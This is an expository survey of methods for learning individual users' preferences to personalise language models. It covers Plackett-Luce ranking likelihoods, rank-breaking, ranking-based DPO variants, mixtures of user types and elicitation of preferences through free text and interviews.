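A few rankings from one user aren't enough to train a large neural network from scratch. It is more practical to fit only the user's weights on fixed features, as UserAlign does. Zhu and colleagues analyse this kind of reward. If the user ranks the risotto first, then the curry, the steak and the fajitas, the weights reproduce this order when the weight on heat is negative and the sum of the two weights is positive. UserAlign reached the same conclusion after two comparisons. Under the Plackett-Luce model, this conclusion is only probable, so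 later rankings can overturn it.

With so little data, the fit also needs a limit on the size of the weights. If some set of weights reproduces every ranking, doubling those weights makes the rankings more probable, so without a limit the weights would grow indefinitely. Zhu and colleagues impose such a limit.

They also warn against returning the response with the highest estimated reward, because it may be unlike anything the user has ranked and its estimate may be high by chance. In one example with four options, picking the highest estimate falls short of the best option by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the system has. Their alternative subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing, and its shortfall shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. This seems especially relevant to personalisation, where the system may have to choose after a handful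 of answers.

A language model can also be trained directly on rankings. DPO uses an implied reward, β ln(p/p₀), where p is the model's probability of writing the response, p₀ is the frozen copy's probability and β is a constant. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, put this reward into the Plackett-Luce loss in place of r. The full reward has another term that depends only on the prompt, but it cancels because the loss depends only on gaps between rewards. With two responses, the result is ordinary DPO.

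*Mult-DPO* (2026), which trains language models to recommend products, explains that if users tick their favourites without ordering them, the Plackett-Luce likelihood has to add up the probabilities of all the orders they might have had in mind. In the example, a user ticks A and B with probability 4/8 × 2/4 + 2/8 × 4/6, or about 0.42. This sum has two terms for two favourites, but would have 40,320 for eight.

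### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers often avoid the Plackett-Luce likelihood by splitting each ranking into pairwise comparisons and treating them as independent, a method called rank-breaking. They do this because they can then use software for pairwise comparisons without changing it. OpenAI used rank-breaking on the rankings it collected for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions.

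Breaking a full ranking into pairs is valid. If a user's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, A comes above B with probability w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)), whatever else is on the list. Each implied pair, taken alone, therefore follows the Bradley-Terry model. Han and Xu prove that rank-breaking of full rankings is consistent, meaning that the estimates converge on the true utilities as data accumulate.

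Rank-breaking loses a little precision. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, both methods converge but the full likelihood has a smaller variance in large samples. According to Han and Xu's formulas, rank-breaking increases the standard error by about 3% for rankings of four equally good responses and 6% for rankings of seven. The difference was also slight in their simulations.

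Overconfidence is a more serious problem. A system that counts a ranking of four as six independent comparisons will overestimate the precision of its estimates. In the same example, the true standard errors are 29% larger than the system would calculate. If it stops asking questions once its calculated confidence in the favourite is high enough, it will stop too early. Using Han and Xu's formula avoids this because it accounts for the dependence between pairs.

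Rank-breaking can estimate strengths wrongly, even with unlimited data, when the user gives only part of an order. Suppose dishes A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and the system asks only which is the worst. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the user names C 61% of the time, B 29% and A 10%. Rank-breaking records each answer as two defeats for the dish named. B then loses to A in 29% of the answers, and A loses to B in 10%, so A seems to win 73% of their contests instead of the true 67%. The fitted strength of A is therefore 2.7 times that of B, although it should be only twice.

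Khetan and Oh, building on earlier work by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, give a rule for avoiding this. The system may use a pair only if it knows whether each of the other responses came above or below the pair's winner. It must then compare that winner with every response below it and weight those comparisons equally. The favourite in a best-of-k choice meets this condition, and so does each response in a top-m ranking. When the user names only the worst of three responses, neither of the other two meets it, because the system doesn't know which of them the user prefers.

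The exact likelihood remains correct for partial orders, but it can be slow to compute. If a user reveals which response is in tenth place and which nine are above it, without ordering those nine, the system has to add up the probabilities of 362,880 orders. Khetan and Oh studied rank-breaking for this reason. A system that shows a user four or five responses can use the exact likelihood without this difficulty.

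For top-m rankings, Khetan and Oh found that rank-breaking could match the full likelihood in simulations if each response's wins shared a total weight of one. In a full ranking of four, the favourite's three wins count for a third each, the runner-up's two wins count for half each, and the third-placed response's single win counts fully. Weighting all pairs equally gave larger errors.

Their simulations also suggest that, with few data, an inconsistent method can have smaller errors than a consistent one because its estimates vary less from sample to sample. That may be the more relevant case for someone with five answers from one user.

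### Near-duplicates

The assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when two responses are almost the same. Suppose a user likes dinner suggestions A and B equally, and the system also shows B′, which is B with a different garnish. The user is still choosing between two kinds of dinner, so they pick A half the time and each version of B a quarter of the time. A Plackett-Luce fit to these best-only answers gives A twice the strength of B, whereas a fit to choices between only A and B would give them equal strength.

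Full rankings don't automatically solve this problem. Suppose the same user always puts B and B′ next to each other, with A above both half the time and below both the other half. The Plackett-Luce likelihood then errs in the other direction, giving A only 0.78 times the strength of B. Whenever B or B′ comes first, the other version also finishes ahead of A, which counts as further evidence against A in the model. Rank-breaking correctly gives A and B equal strength, because A comes above B in exactly half of the rankings.

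Near-duplicates are likely in practice, as the many chicken dishes in the UserAlign paper suggest. The simplest remedy is to compare the responses' features and remove near-duplicates before asking the user anything.

A developer can also change the choice model. In a nested logit model, the user in effect chooses a kind of dinner and then a version of it. A probit model can give similar responses similar errors. Tang and Feng mention both as possible replacements for Plackett-Luce in training but test neither. *Best-item Learning in Random Utility Models with Subset Choices* (2020) proves that rank-breaking can find the best item efficiently even without independence of irrelevant alternatives. But the proof assumes that the items' errors are independent, which is unlikely for near-duplicates.

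### Careless lower ranks and display order

The Plackett-Luce model also assumes that the user takes as much care over the last places as over the first, but someone choosing dinner may not. Under the model, the user in the example puts the steak above the fajitas 68% of the time. If they order these two dishes at random because they want neither, that falls to 50%, and the system underestimates the gap between the dishes' utilities. The dishes differ only in spiciness, so the system also underestimates how much the user dislikes spicy food, which could affect its choice between dishes they do want.

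A top-m likelihood avoids this problem by ignoring the order of the lower places. In the table of pushes above, a top-two ranking pushes C and D down equally, whereas a full ranking treats them very differently. The designer can ask only for the top m, or collect a full ranking and fit the model only to its top m places.

When the system uses only the top places of a ranking, it learns less about responses the user dislikes. In Khetan and Oh's simulations, answers about only the top places gave much larger errors for the weaker items than answers spread over the whole ranking. The simulated users were equally careful throughout, so the larger errors show what a developer loses by discarding good answers. This loss matters little if the system only has to find a response the user likes. If it also has to learn what to avoid, the developer can ask separately which response is the worst and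 use the exact likelihood.

The on-screen order of the responses may also affect the ranking. A user who drags responses into place could leave some of them where they started, and the system would record this as a preference. Shuffling the responses stops the same one from benefiting every time, but one user may give only three rankings, which is too few for the effect to average out. A developer could store the starting order and add a bonus for each starting position to the utilities, estimating the bonuses from many users. A bonus of 0.5 for the first of two equally good responses would raise its chance of being ranked first from 50% to 62%.

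### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

Tang and Feng's training method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO), can use different choice models. They compare Plackett-Luce with the Mallows-RMJ model, in which the chance of choosing a response depends only on its position in an underlying order. Each step down the order multiplies that chance by a number φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, the user picks the best of four responses 53% of the time, and the others 27%, 13% and 7%. In a pairwise comparison with the same φ, the user picks the better response 67% of the time, whether it is slightly better or far better.

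The Mallows-RMJ model does not account for strength of preference, which is a drawback for estimating utilities. But Tang and Feng suggest that this omission makes it less sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

In their main experiment, they generated several responses to each prompt in a public dataset and had a reward model rank them. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on different parts of these rankings. GPT-4.1-mini judged the trained models' answers against those from versions of GPT-4 on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The figures below are the percentages of these comparisons that the trained model won. AlpacaEval also has a version that adjusts for length, since judges tend to favour longer answers.

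| Training method | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO on pairs | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 |
| DPO on all pairs implied by the top two | 38.5 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, best only | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 |
| Mallows-RMJ, best only | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 |
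| Mallows-RMJ, top two | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 |

The best method beats ordinary DPO by almost 13 points on AlpacaEval, but by less than one point after adjusting for length. Much of the improvement seems to come from longer answers. The method also beats DPO by 4.6 points on Arena-Hard, without an adjustment for length. On two other language models, its length-adjusted score is 6 points higher than DPO's (Mistral-7B-Instruct) and 2 points lower (Gemma-2-9B-it).

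Ranking a second response made little difference under Plackett-Luce. Under Mallows-RMJ it added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval, about the standard error of each score. The choice of ranking model mattered more. Mallows-RMJ trained on pairs scored higher than Plackett-Luce trained on the top two, except when scores were adjusted for length.

DPO on the pairs implied by the rankings did worst in the table. The proofs that rank-breaking is consistent assume unlimited data and a correct model of choice, so this result doesn't contradict them. But it suggests that a developer training a language model shouldn't rely on those proofs, and should test rank-breaking against a loss for the ranking itself.

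Tang and Feng also varied how many of five responses were ranked, using the Mallows-RMJ model. AlpacaEval scores were 53.0 for ranking the top two, 52.6 for the top three and 51.1 for the top four, again with standard errors of about 1.7. They suggest that longer rankings may do less well because the lower places are harder to judge. That is plausible for people, but fatigue and carelessness don't affect a reward model that ranks by score, and the differences are too small to establish a decline. Showing more responses may have helped a little. When only the best response was picked, the score rose from 48.7 with two responses to 50.5 with three and 51.2 with five.

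### Full likelihood against rank-breaking in practice

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, compare the Plackett-Luce likelihood with rank-breaking more directly, by using each to train reward models on the same kind of rankings. A simulated robot arm learns to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, ranks three, four or five pictures of the robot's attempts by how close each is to completing the task. These rankings train a reward model, which is then used to train the robot. Each run used four rankings, or four pairwise comparisons, in each of 182 rounds, and the researchers repeated every version five times. The table shows the average percentage of successful attempts at the end of the runs.

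| Feedback and fit | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | 89 | 39 | 38 |
| Rankings of four, Plackett-Luce | 86 | 48 | 41 |
| Rankings of four, rank-breaking | 84 | 52 | 45 |
| Rankings of five, Plackett-Luce | 81 | 54 | 26 |
| Rankings of five, rank-breaking | 89 | 47 | 7 |

The two ways of fitting rankings differ noticeably only on the button task with rankings of five, where Plackett-Luce succeeded 26% of the time and rank-breaking 7%. The p-value was 0.045, but it rose to 0.405 after correction for the researchers' nine comparisons. The other differences could easily be chance too. Results varied so much between runs that some averages had standard errors of around 20 points. The difference in precision is only about 4% for rankings of five equally good items, according to Han and Xu's formulas, and five runs could not have detected a difference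 that small.

More surprisingly, rankings didn't clearly beat pairwise comparisons, even though each ranking should have carried more information. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain, and the images in a larger set may have been harder to rank. Katkuri and colleagues also cite Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that rank-breaking ran faster and gave better results than the full likelihood on the same rankings. A developer can therefore reasonably start with rank-breaking for full rankings and compare it with the Plackett-Luce likelihood if there is enough data to tell them apart.

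### From one ranking to many users

Neither RCPO nor the robot study fits utilities for individual users. Tang and Feng use RCPO to train on one reward model's rankings, as though everyone had the same preferences, and the robot tasks have correct answers that don't depend on taste. The results of both studies help in choosing a training method, but they don't show how many rankings a system needs from one person.

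In *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017) learn separate utilities for each user, all together, by assuming that a few hidden factors, such as quality and price, account for most differences in taste. Each user has numbers for how much they care about each factor, and each item has numbers for how much of each factor it has. With 1,000 users, 500 items and five factors, the system has to learn about 7,500 numbers instead of 500,000 utilities.

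Negahban and colleagues show that when each user ranks k items, about 1/k as many rankings are needed as pairwise comparisons. This agrees with Saha and Gopalan's result for a single set of utilities. It has a similar limitation, since it assumes that every answer follows the Plackett-Luce model.

The method relies on many users judging the same items, as customers of an online shop do. A language model may write new responses for each user, so a developer would have to describe the responses by shared features. The method also places users on a continuous range of tastes. A mixture of Plackett-Luce models is a special case in which each user belongs to one of a few types.

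## Using rankings to tell different kinds of user apart

When a system has only a few rankings from a new user, it can assume that the user shares the other preferences of earlier users who gave similar rankings. To do this, it has to work out what kinds of user exist and how common each kind is. The simplest approach assumes there are only a few kinds.

Datasets usually contain few answers from each person, which makes it hard to tell different kinds of user apart. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out that an Arena dataset from January 2024 held 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, an average of fewer than three each. The task is hardest when each person gives only one answer. Anonymous data are no better, because the system can't tell which answers came from the same person.

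### One pairwise answer from each user

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) study this case in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. Like UserAlign, they assume that a user's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary between users. They ask whether unlimited data, with one answer per user, would reveal how the weights are distributed across the population.

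Pairwise comparisons would not be enough to tell different kinds of user apart. Suppose half the users have certain weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. If the first half choose A over B with probability p, the other half do so with probability 1 − p, and A wins 50% of the comparisons overall. This is true for every pair and any weights, so the answers can't show whether users care a great deal or not at all. Uneven groups cause the same problem because users with opposite weights cancel out, as in the earlier example of a 60/40 split.

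### Why a third response helps

Suppose a system offers a mild, a medium and a hot curry. Half the users have utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for them, and the other half have −2, 0 and 2. In a three-way choice, a user from the first group picks the mild curry with probability e^2/(e^2 + e^0 + e^−2), or 87%, the medium one 12% of the time and the hot one 2%. For the second group, the mild and hot figures are swapped. The table compares this population with two others.

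| Population | Mild beats medium | Mild beats hot | Best of three: mild, medium, hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half like mild food, half like hot | 50% | 50% | 44%, 12%, 44% |
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Everyone likes mild and hot equally, and medium less | 79% | 50% | 44%, 12%, 44% |

Pairwise comparisons can't distinguish the two opposed groups from a population of indifferent users, but three-way choices can. Three-way choices from this one menu still can't rule out a population in which everyone dislikes medium curry. The assumption about features does rule it out, because if utility is a weight multiplied by heat, nobody can like both extremes more than the middle.

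Even with that assumption, one menu isn't enough to tell populations apart. Suppose 31% of users are indifferent, and the rest divide equally between those with utilities of 4, 0 and −4 for the mild, medium and hot curries and those with the reverse. This population also chooses the three curries 44%, 12% and 44% of the time, so the system has to vary the menu to distinguish it from the original one. If the curries are half as far apart in heat, 24% of the original population choose the medium one, compared with 19% of the new population.

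The general theorem applies when each question has at least three responses and each user picks the best response to one question, without ranking the rest. The users' choices then determine the whole distribution of weights. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved this in econometrics, for a model that economists have used for decades to study choices between products, and Chidambaram and colleagues apply it to language models.

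When responses differ only slightly, adding a third helps show how much users' preferences vary. Suppose two curries differ in heat by a small amount d, and a user's weight on heat is b. The chance of picking the hotter one is about 1/2 + bd/4 − (bd)³/48. Because b appears only in odd powers, pooled answers reveal the average weight and the average cubed weight, but not the average squared weight, which would show how far users differ. With three curries spaced d apart, the chance of picking the middle one is about 1/3 − (bd)²/9, so pooled answers do reveal the average squared weight.

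The theorem requires extreme weights to be rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution. It also requires the features to vary over a continuous range that includes zero, which real responses can only approximate. Finally, the choice of responses must not depend on the user's type. A system that selects each question using the user's earlier answers breaks this condition after the first question, so a developer who wants to rely on the theorem should collect some answers to randomly chosen sets of responses.

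Assuming unlimited data can also obscure how many answers a real system would need. With utilities of 2, 0 and −2, about 20 three-way answers are enough to put the medium curry's expected share two standard errors below a third. With utilities of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, it takes about 1,300.

Once the system has learned the types of user, pairs may work better than three-way choices for classifying a new user. In the curry example, a choice between mild and hot identifies the user's type correctly 98% of the time. A three-way choice does so only 93% of the time, because a user who picks the medium curry could be either type. A developer could therefore use three-way choices to discover the types and well-chosen pairs to assign users to them.

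### Sorting users with expectation-maximisation

The theorem doesn't say how to find the types. Chidambaram and colleagues do this with expectation-maximisation, a standard method for data that come from several unlabelled groups. Their version, EM-DPO, trains one language model for each type and repeats three steps:

1. For each user and each type, multiply the type's estimated share of the population by the probability that its model gives to all of that user's answers. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1 for each user.
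2. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities across users.
3. Retrain each type's model with DPO on everyone's answers, weighting each answer by the probability that the user belongs to that type.

Suppose the current models give the two groups utilities of 1, 0, −1 and −1, 0, 1 for the three curries, and the groups have equal shares. A user who picks the mild curry belongs to the first group with probability 0.88, so their answer gets a weight of 0.88 in training that group's model and 0.12 in training the other's. As the models improve, the assignments become more certain. If the models started identical, every user would be equally likely to belong to each group and the models would never separate. The researchers therefore start with a rough grouping from a simpler clustering method, and acknowledge that a poor start can lead to a poor result.

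They tested the method on 990 short phrases describing personality traits, such as "act wild and crazy". Each simulated user belonged to one of three types and gave one answer, choosing the phrase that suited them best from two or three. Types 1 and 2 each made up 30% of users and had exactly opposite weights, so choices between two phrases could not tell them apart. The table shows how often the trained models predicted new choices correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

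| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% | 58.0% |
| EM-DPO, best of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| One model per type, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% |

This pattern fits the theory. With pairs, EM-DPO does no better on average than one model for everyone, while with three-way choices it improves results for the two opposed types. But the improvement is only a small part of what would be possible if the types were known, and results for type 3 are slightly worse. With the 256 evaluation examples that the paper lists, each figure would have a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could explain some of the differences. A three-way choice also carries a third more information than a pairwise one, which would help even if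 pairs were enough to identify the types.

The figures also assume that the system uses the right model for each type. The researchers picked whichever trained model did best on that type's test data, but a real system would have to infer the type from the user's answers. For users whose type is unknown, they train a single combined model to minimise the largest loss for any type, where loss is the shortfall in reward compared with that type's own model. On the personality data, the largest loss was 3.44, compared with 4.14 for ordinary DPO.

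### When each type can have any utilities

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, reach a less encouraging conclusion. They prove that even unlimited rankings of a fixed set of m items can fail to determine k types of user when m ≤ 2k − 1. Two types therefore need at least four items, and three types at least six. They assume that everyone ranks all the items according to the Plackett-Luce model, and that no features link the items, so each type can have any utilities. Four items are enough for two types, but they only conjecture that 2k items are enough for larger k.

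Suppose there are two types of user and three dinners, A, B and C. All users like B and C equally, and the two types differ only in how much they like A. In one population, half the users put A first 20% of the time and the other half put it first 80% of the time. In another, about a third put A first 10% of the time and the rest put it first 69% of the time. In both populations, A comes first in 50% of rankings, second in 22% and last in 28%. Because B and C are interchangeable, each of the six possible rankings is as common in one population as in the other.

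The general proof uses the same idea. If all the items but one are tied, only the position of the remaining item matters. The rankings then give only m different frequencies, which is too few to identify k types when m ≤ 2k − 1.

Exact ties like these are unusual, and Zhao and colleagues also show that the types are almost always identifiable under a milder condition. "Almost always" means that the exceptions would have zero probability if utilities and group sizes were drawn at random from a continuous range. Under this condition, six items are enough for two types, eight for six types and ten for 24 types.

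Pairs also do better by this standard. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, prove that pairwise comparisons alone almost always identify two types if there are at least five items. With five items, there are ten pairs and nine unknowns: four utility gaps for each type and the size of one group. With four items, there are only six pairs for seven unknowns. One exception is two equal groups with exactly opposite tastes. Real groups will rarely be exact opposites, but if they are close, a system may need a great many answers to tell them apart.

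Users don't always have to rank every item. Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, show that rankings of the top three items are enough to tell two types of user apart, as are rankings of the top two combined with pairwise comparisons. Choosing only the best item from each set also works if the data include sets of two, three and four items. It can fail if no set has more than three items, which seems to contradict the theorem of Fox and colleagues.

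### How features reconcile the two results

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example, adapted here to use the four dinners from earlier sections and users who never make errors. In each population, half the users have one ranking and half have the other.

| Population | Half the users | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First | Risotto, curry, steak, fajitas | Curry, risotto, fajitas, steak |
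| Second | Risotto, curry, fajitas, steak | Curry, risotto, steak, fajitas |

If each user ranks only three of the dinners, the two populations give identical results, whichever three the system shows. If it shows risotto, steak and fajitas, for example, half the users in each population rank the steak above the fajitas and half do the reverse. Rankings of all four dinners distinguish the populations because they show which preferences occur together in the same user.

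The features of the dinners can also distinguish the two populations. The curry is spicier than the risotto, and the fajitas are spicier than the steak. In the first population, some users like heat and the others dislike it. In the second, half the users like heat only in meat dishes and the other half like it only in plant-based ones. If a user's utility is a weighted sum of how spicy a dish is and whether it is plant-based, no user can have the tastes found in the second population, so the system can rule that population out without asking for longer rankings.

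Chidambaram and colleagues assume features of this kind, so an answer about one set of responses also gives information about every other set. Zhao and colleagues don't assume them, so they have to learn each item's utility separately. A language model's responses share features, but a developer won't know all of them. If some users like heat only in meat dishes, a system whose only features are heat and plants will infer the wrong types of user, however much data it has.

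### MoPLEx

Li and colleagues try to get around the limit on ranking length without asking users to rank more responses. Their method, MoPLEx, generates extra responses with the base language model and places them, unordered, below everything the user ranked. It then fits a mixture of Plackett-Luce models with expectation-maximisation, using a small set of additional parameters for each type of user. Scoring every response exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method scores a few exactly and estimates the rest from how the score changes with the text. In one test, this shortcut reduced accuracy by less than a point.

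The researchers used two datasets. UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, ranked by helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they follow instructions. These four criteria serve as the types of user, although they aren't people. The second dataset, a subset of PERSONA, has pairwise comparisons for 12 simulated people. The table shows how often each method found the right type and how often it ordered two responses correctly.

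| Method | UltraFeedback, type | UltraFeedback, order | PERSONA, type | PERSONA, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | – | 63.3% | – | 57.7% |
| Best earlier mixture, using pairs | 27.2% | 60.6% | 19.6% | 53.2% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

The earlier mixtures, including EM-DPO, identify the right type on UltraFeedback barely more often than the 25% expected from random guessing. MoPLEx does far better. The figures for ordering may be too high, because the formula for assigning a ranking to a type uses the ranking itself. The method may therefore use a ranking to select the model that best explains it, then test that model on predicting the same ranking.

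The extra responses can't make the types identifiable. Li and colleagues prove that longer rankings identify the types, but their proof assumes that a new response could end up anywhere in a ranking. In training, the algorithm always puts the new responses last, whatever the user thinks of them, so their position carries no information about the user. If users rank three of the four dinners and the system adds a fifth dish at the bottom of every ranking, the two populations in the earlier example still produce identical data. To tell them apart, the system would have to ask users to rank the new dish.

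The new responses may not belong at the bottom either. In a check with reward models trained on UltraFeedback, just over 81% of them scored below the existing responses, so almost a fifth may be misplaced. The check compared a small model's output, sampled with increased randomness, with responses from an established dataset. In a personalised system, the same model would probably write both the responses the user ranked and the new ones. If they were equally good on average, a new response would belong below all four ranked ones only a fifth of the time.

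Adding the responses seems to help in practice. Without them, accuracy at ordering UltraFeedback responses fell from 75.0% to 70.7%, though results varied by almost 3 points between runs. The added responses may help simply by teaching the model more about what makes a response good. Using one model instead of a mixture lowered accuracy more, to 65.5%. Splitting the rankings into pairs lowered it only to 71.6%, still 11 points above the best earlier mixture. Most of the advantage over earlier methods therefore seems not to come from the Plackett-Luce likelihood.

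Pairs shouldn't be able to identify 12 freely chosen types, so the PERSONA result needs explaining. The way the comparisons were made may explain it. In *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote an ordinary answer and then rewrote it to reflect a particular person's values, and the rewritten version counted as the winner. (A language model playing that person agreed 96% of the time.) The winning text can therefore reveal who the user is. The earlier mixtures had the same clue but made little use of it, so MoPLEx may be better at using it. But the clue would be missing in a system that shows everyone the same responses.

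Li and colleagues also ran a cleaner test, in which each response was a list of numbers and each type of user ranked responses by a different number in the list. With three or four types, assigning users to types from pairwise comparisons was little better than random, even with 100,000 answers, while longer rankings worked much better. This is good evidence that ranking length matters when users have actually ranked all the responses.

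### When each user gives several answers

Longer rankings help partly because they record several preferences from the same person, but a system can also get these by asking separate questions. In the four-dinner example, it could ask each user to choose between risotto and curry, then between steak and fajitas. In the first population, everyone picks the milder dish both times or the spicier dish both times, while in the second, everyone picks one milder dish and one spicier dish. Two pairwise comparisons are therefore enough to tell the populations apart, as long as the system records which answers came from the same user. Saravanan and colleagues analyse repeated questions and an abstain button, which provide other information that single forced choices lack.

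Several answers from a user also make it easier to tell which group they belong to. In the EM-DPO example, choosing the mild curry once gave a probability of 0.88 that the user was in the first group. Three such choices from equally informative menus would raise it to 0.998.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested pairwise EM-DPO with several answers per user, simulating 1,500 people from four countries who each answered 32 opinion questions. It predicted 74% of new choices correctly, on an average weighted by group size. A single model for everyone also reached 74%, and separate models trained on each known country reached 75%. Knowing people's countries hardly helped to predict their choices, so the method had little room to improve. Before building a system around user types, a developer should run the same comparison to check whether knowing the types would improve predictions.

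A developer who only needs the response with the highest average utility, as a starting point for new users, doesn't have to identify types of user. Aiyer and Shao show that a system can estimate the average from repeated comparisons by the same user. If a user chooses A over B in W out of d repeats, one of their methods estimates the utility gap as H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and H(0) is 0. If the user chooses A in three out of four repeats, the estimate is H(3) − H(1) = 1.83 − 1 = 0.83.

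For a true gap of 1, this estimate averages 0.46 with one comparison, 0.89 with four and 0.99 with ten. The remaining error shrinks exponentially with the number of repeats, so the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. Averaging over many users removes the random error in each estimate. But people may tire of answering the same question ten times.

With enough varied answers from one person, a system could estimate that person's weights directly. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that this requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features, which would be 64 for the text version of UserAlign. Even that minimum assumes the system has the user's exact probability of choosing each response, but each answer shows only a single choice.

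### What types miss about individuals

Real preferences probably vary continuously, as Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge, so many users will fall between types. Suppose a system has learned two types, with weights of 2 and −2 on heat, and a new user's weight is 0.5. When two dishes differ in heat by 1, this user picks the hotter one 62% of the time. After a hundred answers, the system will almost certainly have placed the user in the first type, and it will predict that they pick the hotter dish 88% of the time. More answers only make it more confident in this wrong prediction, because the probabilities in expectation-maximisation represent uncertainty about which type a user belongs to and don't allow for someone in between.

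Adding types narrows the gaps but leaves fewer users to learn each type from. A better approach is to treat a user's type as a first guess, then adjust the weights as that user gives more answers. Another option is to use continuous hidden factors, as Negahban and colleagues do.

Some preferences have little to do with any group. Castricato and colleagues cite evidence that people's individual values can influence their preferences more than the groups they belong to do. A user who closely matches the mild-food type may also have a nut allergy, which similar users' rankings would never reveal.

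## Asking for free text and reading preferences from it

A user with a nut allergy can simply write "I'm allergic to nuts". But there is no standard formula for turning a sentence into utility estimates, as there is for a ranking.

Users write about their preferences at three moments. They may state a preference in advance, which requires them to foresee what will matter. They may comment on a response when the system asks, which is easier because the response is in front of them, though it's less clear how far the comment applies to other responses. Or they may send an unprompted follow-up message, such as "make it shorter".

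Follow-up messages take no extra effort, since the user wants a better answer anyway. But only some dissatisfied users send one, and the others may just leave. Many messages also contain no preference, so *HyperTrace* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) filters out greetings, typos and clarifications before updating its description of a user.

What people write also depends on how well the system is doing. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player knew what the shapes were worth and sent messages after each round. Messages included praise or criticism ("Not a good move") in 63% of rounds, a description of what was valuable ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%, and an instruction about what the first player should have done in 6%. Descriptions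 were more common early on, and praise became more common as the first player improved. A system that is doing well may therefore receive less informative comments.

### What people write when asked

The best record of what people write about language models is PRISM, a dataset from late 2023. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). Beforehand, participants wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave and a short description of their own values. After each conversation, they wrote what had been good, bad or missing, and what an ideal interaction would have looked like. These comments averaged 29 words and covered content and style.

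Common themes in the instructions were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. These are of limited use for personalisation because nearly everyone wants a model to be accurate. Participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. A system that asks for preferences in advance would probably learn more by asking about things where people differ, such as length or bluntness.

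In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 took part. Shown the instructions they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. Just under half edited them, mostly slightly. The high agreement is encouraging because the share of these participants using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. Still, people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and a broad wish for accuracy is unlikely to change, while narrower preferences could be less stable.

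Participants were also more comfortable with systems that asked them than with systems that inferred things about them. They rated methods based on explicit judgements or stated preferences 74 out of 100 for acceptability, compared with 53 for methods based on chat history, demographics or psychological traits.

### Interviews by a language model

A blank text box leaves it to the user to think of everything that matters. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model interview the user instead, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). After each answer, GPT-4 wrote another question based on the conversation so far. It asked one of three kinds of question:

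- An invented example to judge, such as whether the user would read an article with a given title.
- A yes-or-no question, such as "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"
- An open question, such as what the user's hobbies are and why they enjoy them.

The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and task. The tasks were recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. After five minutes of questions, GPT-4 predicted the user's answers to new cases. The researchers measured how much the questions changed the probability GPT-4 gave to the user's real answers.

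Interviews did better than a paragraph written by the user in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraph on all three tasks, although the moral task had too few participants to establish a difference. Users could answer any question, including a yes-or-no one, in as much detail as they liked. Participants generally found interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and found the yes-or-no questions and examples less demanding.

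Later work has mostly tried to improve the questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to ask broad questions before detailed ones. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains one component to avoid ineffective questions and another to summarise the answers. Its data came from conversations that GPT-4 simulated, so its gains may not carry over to people.

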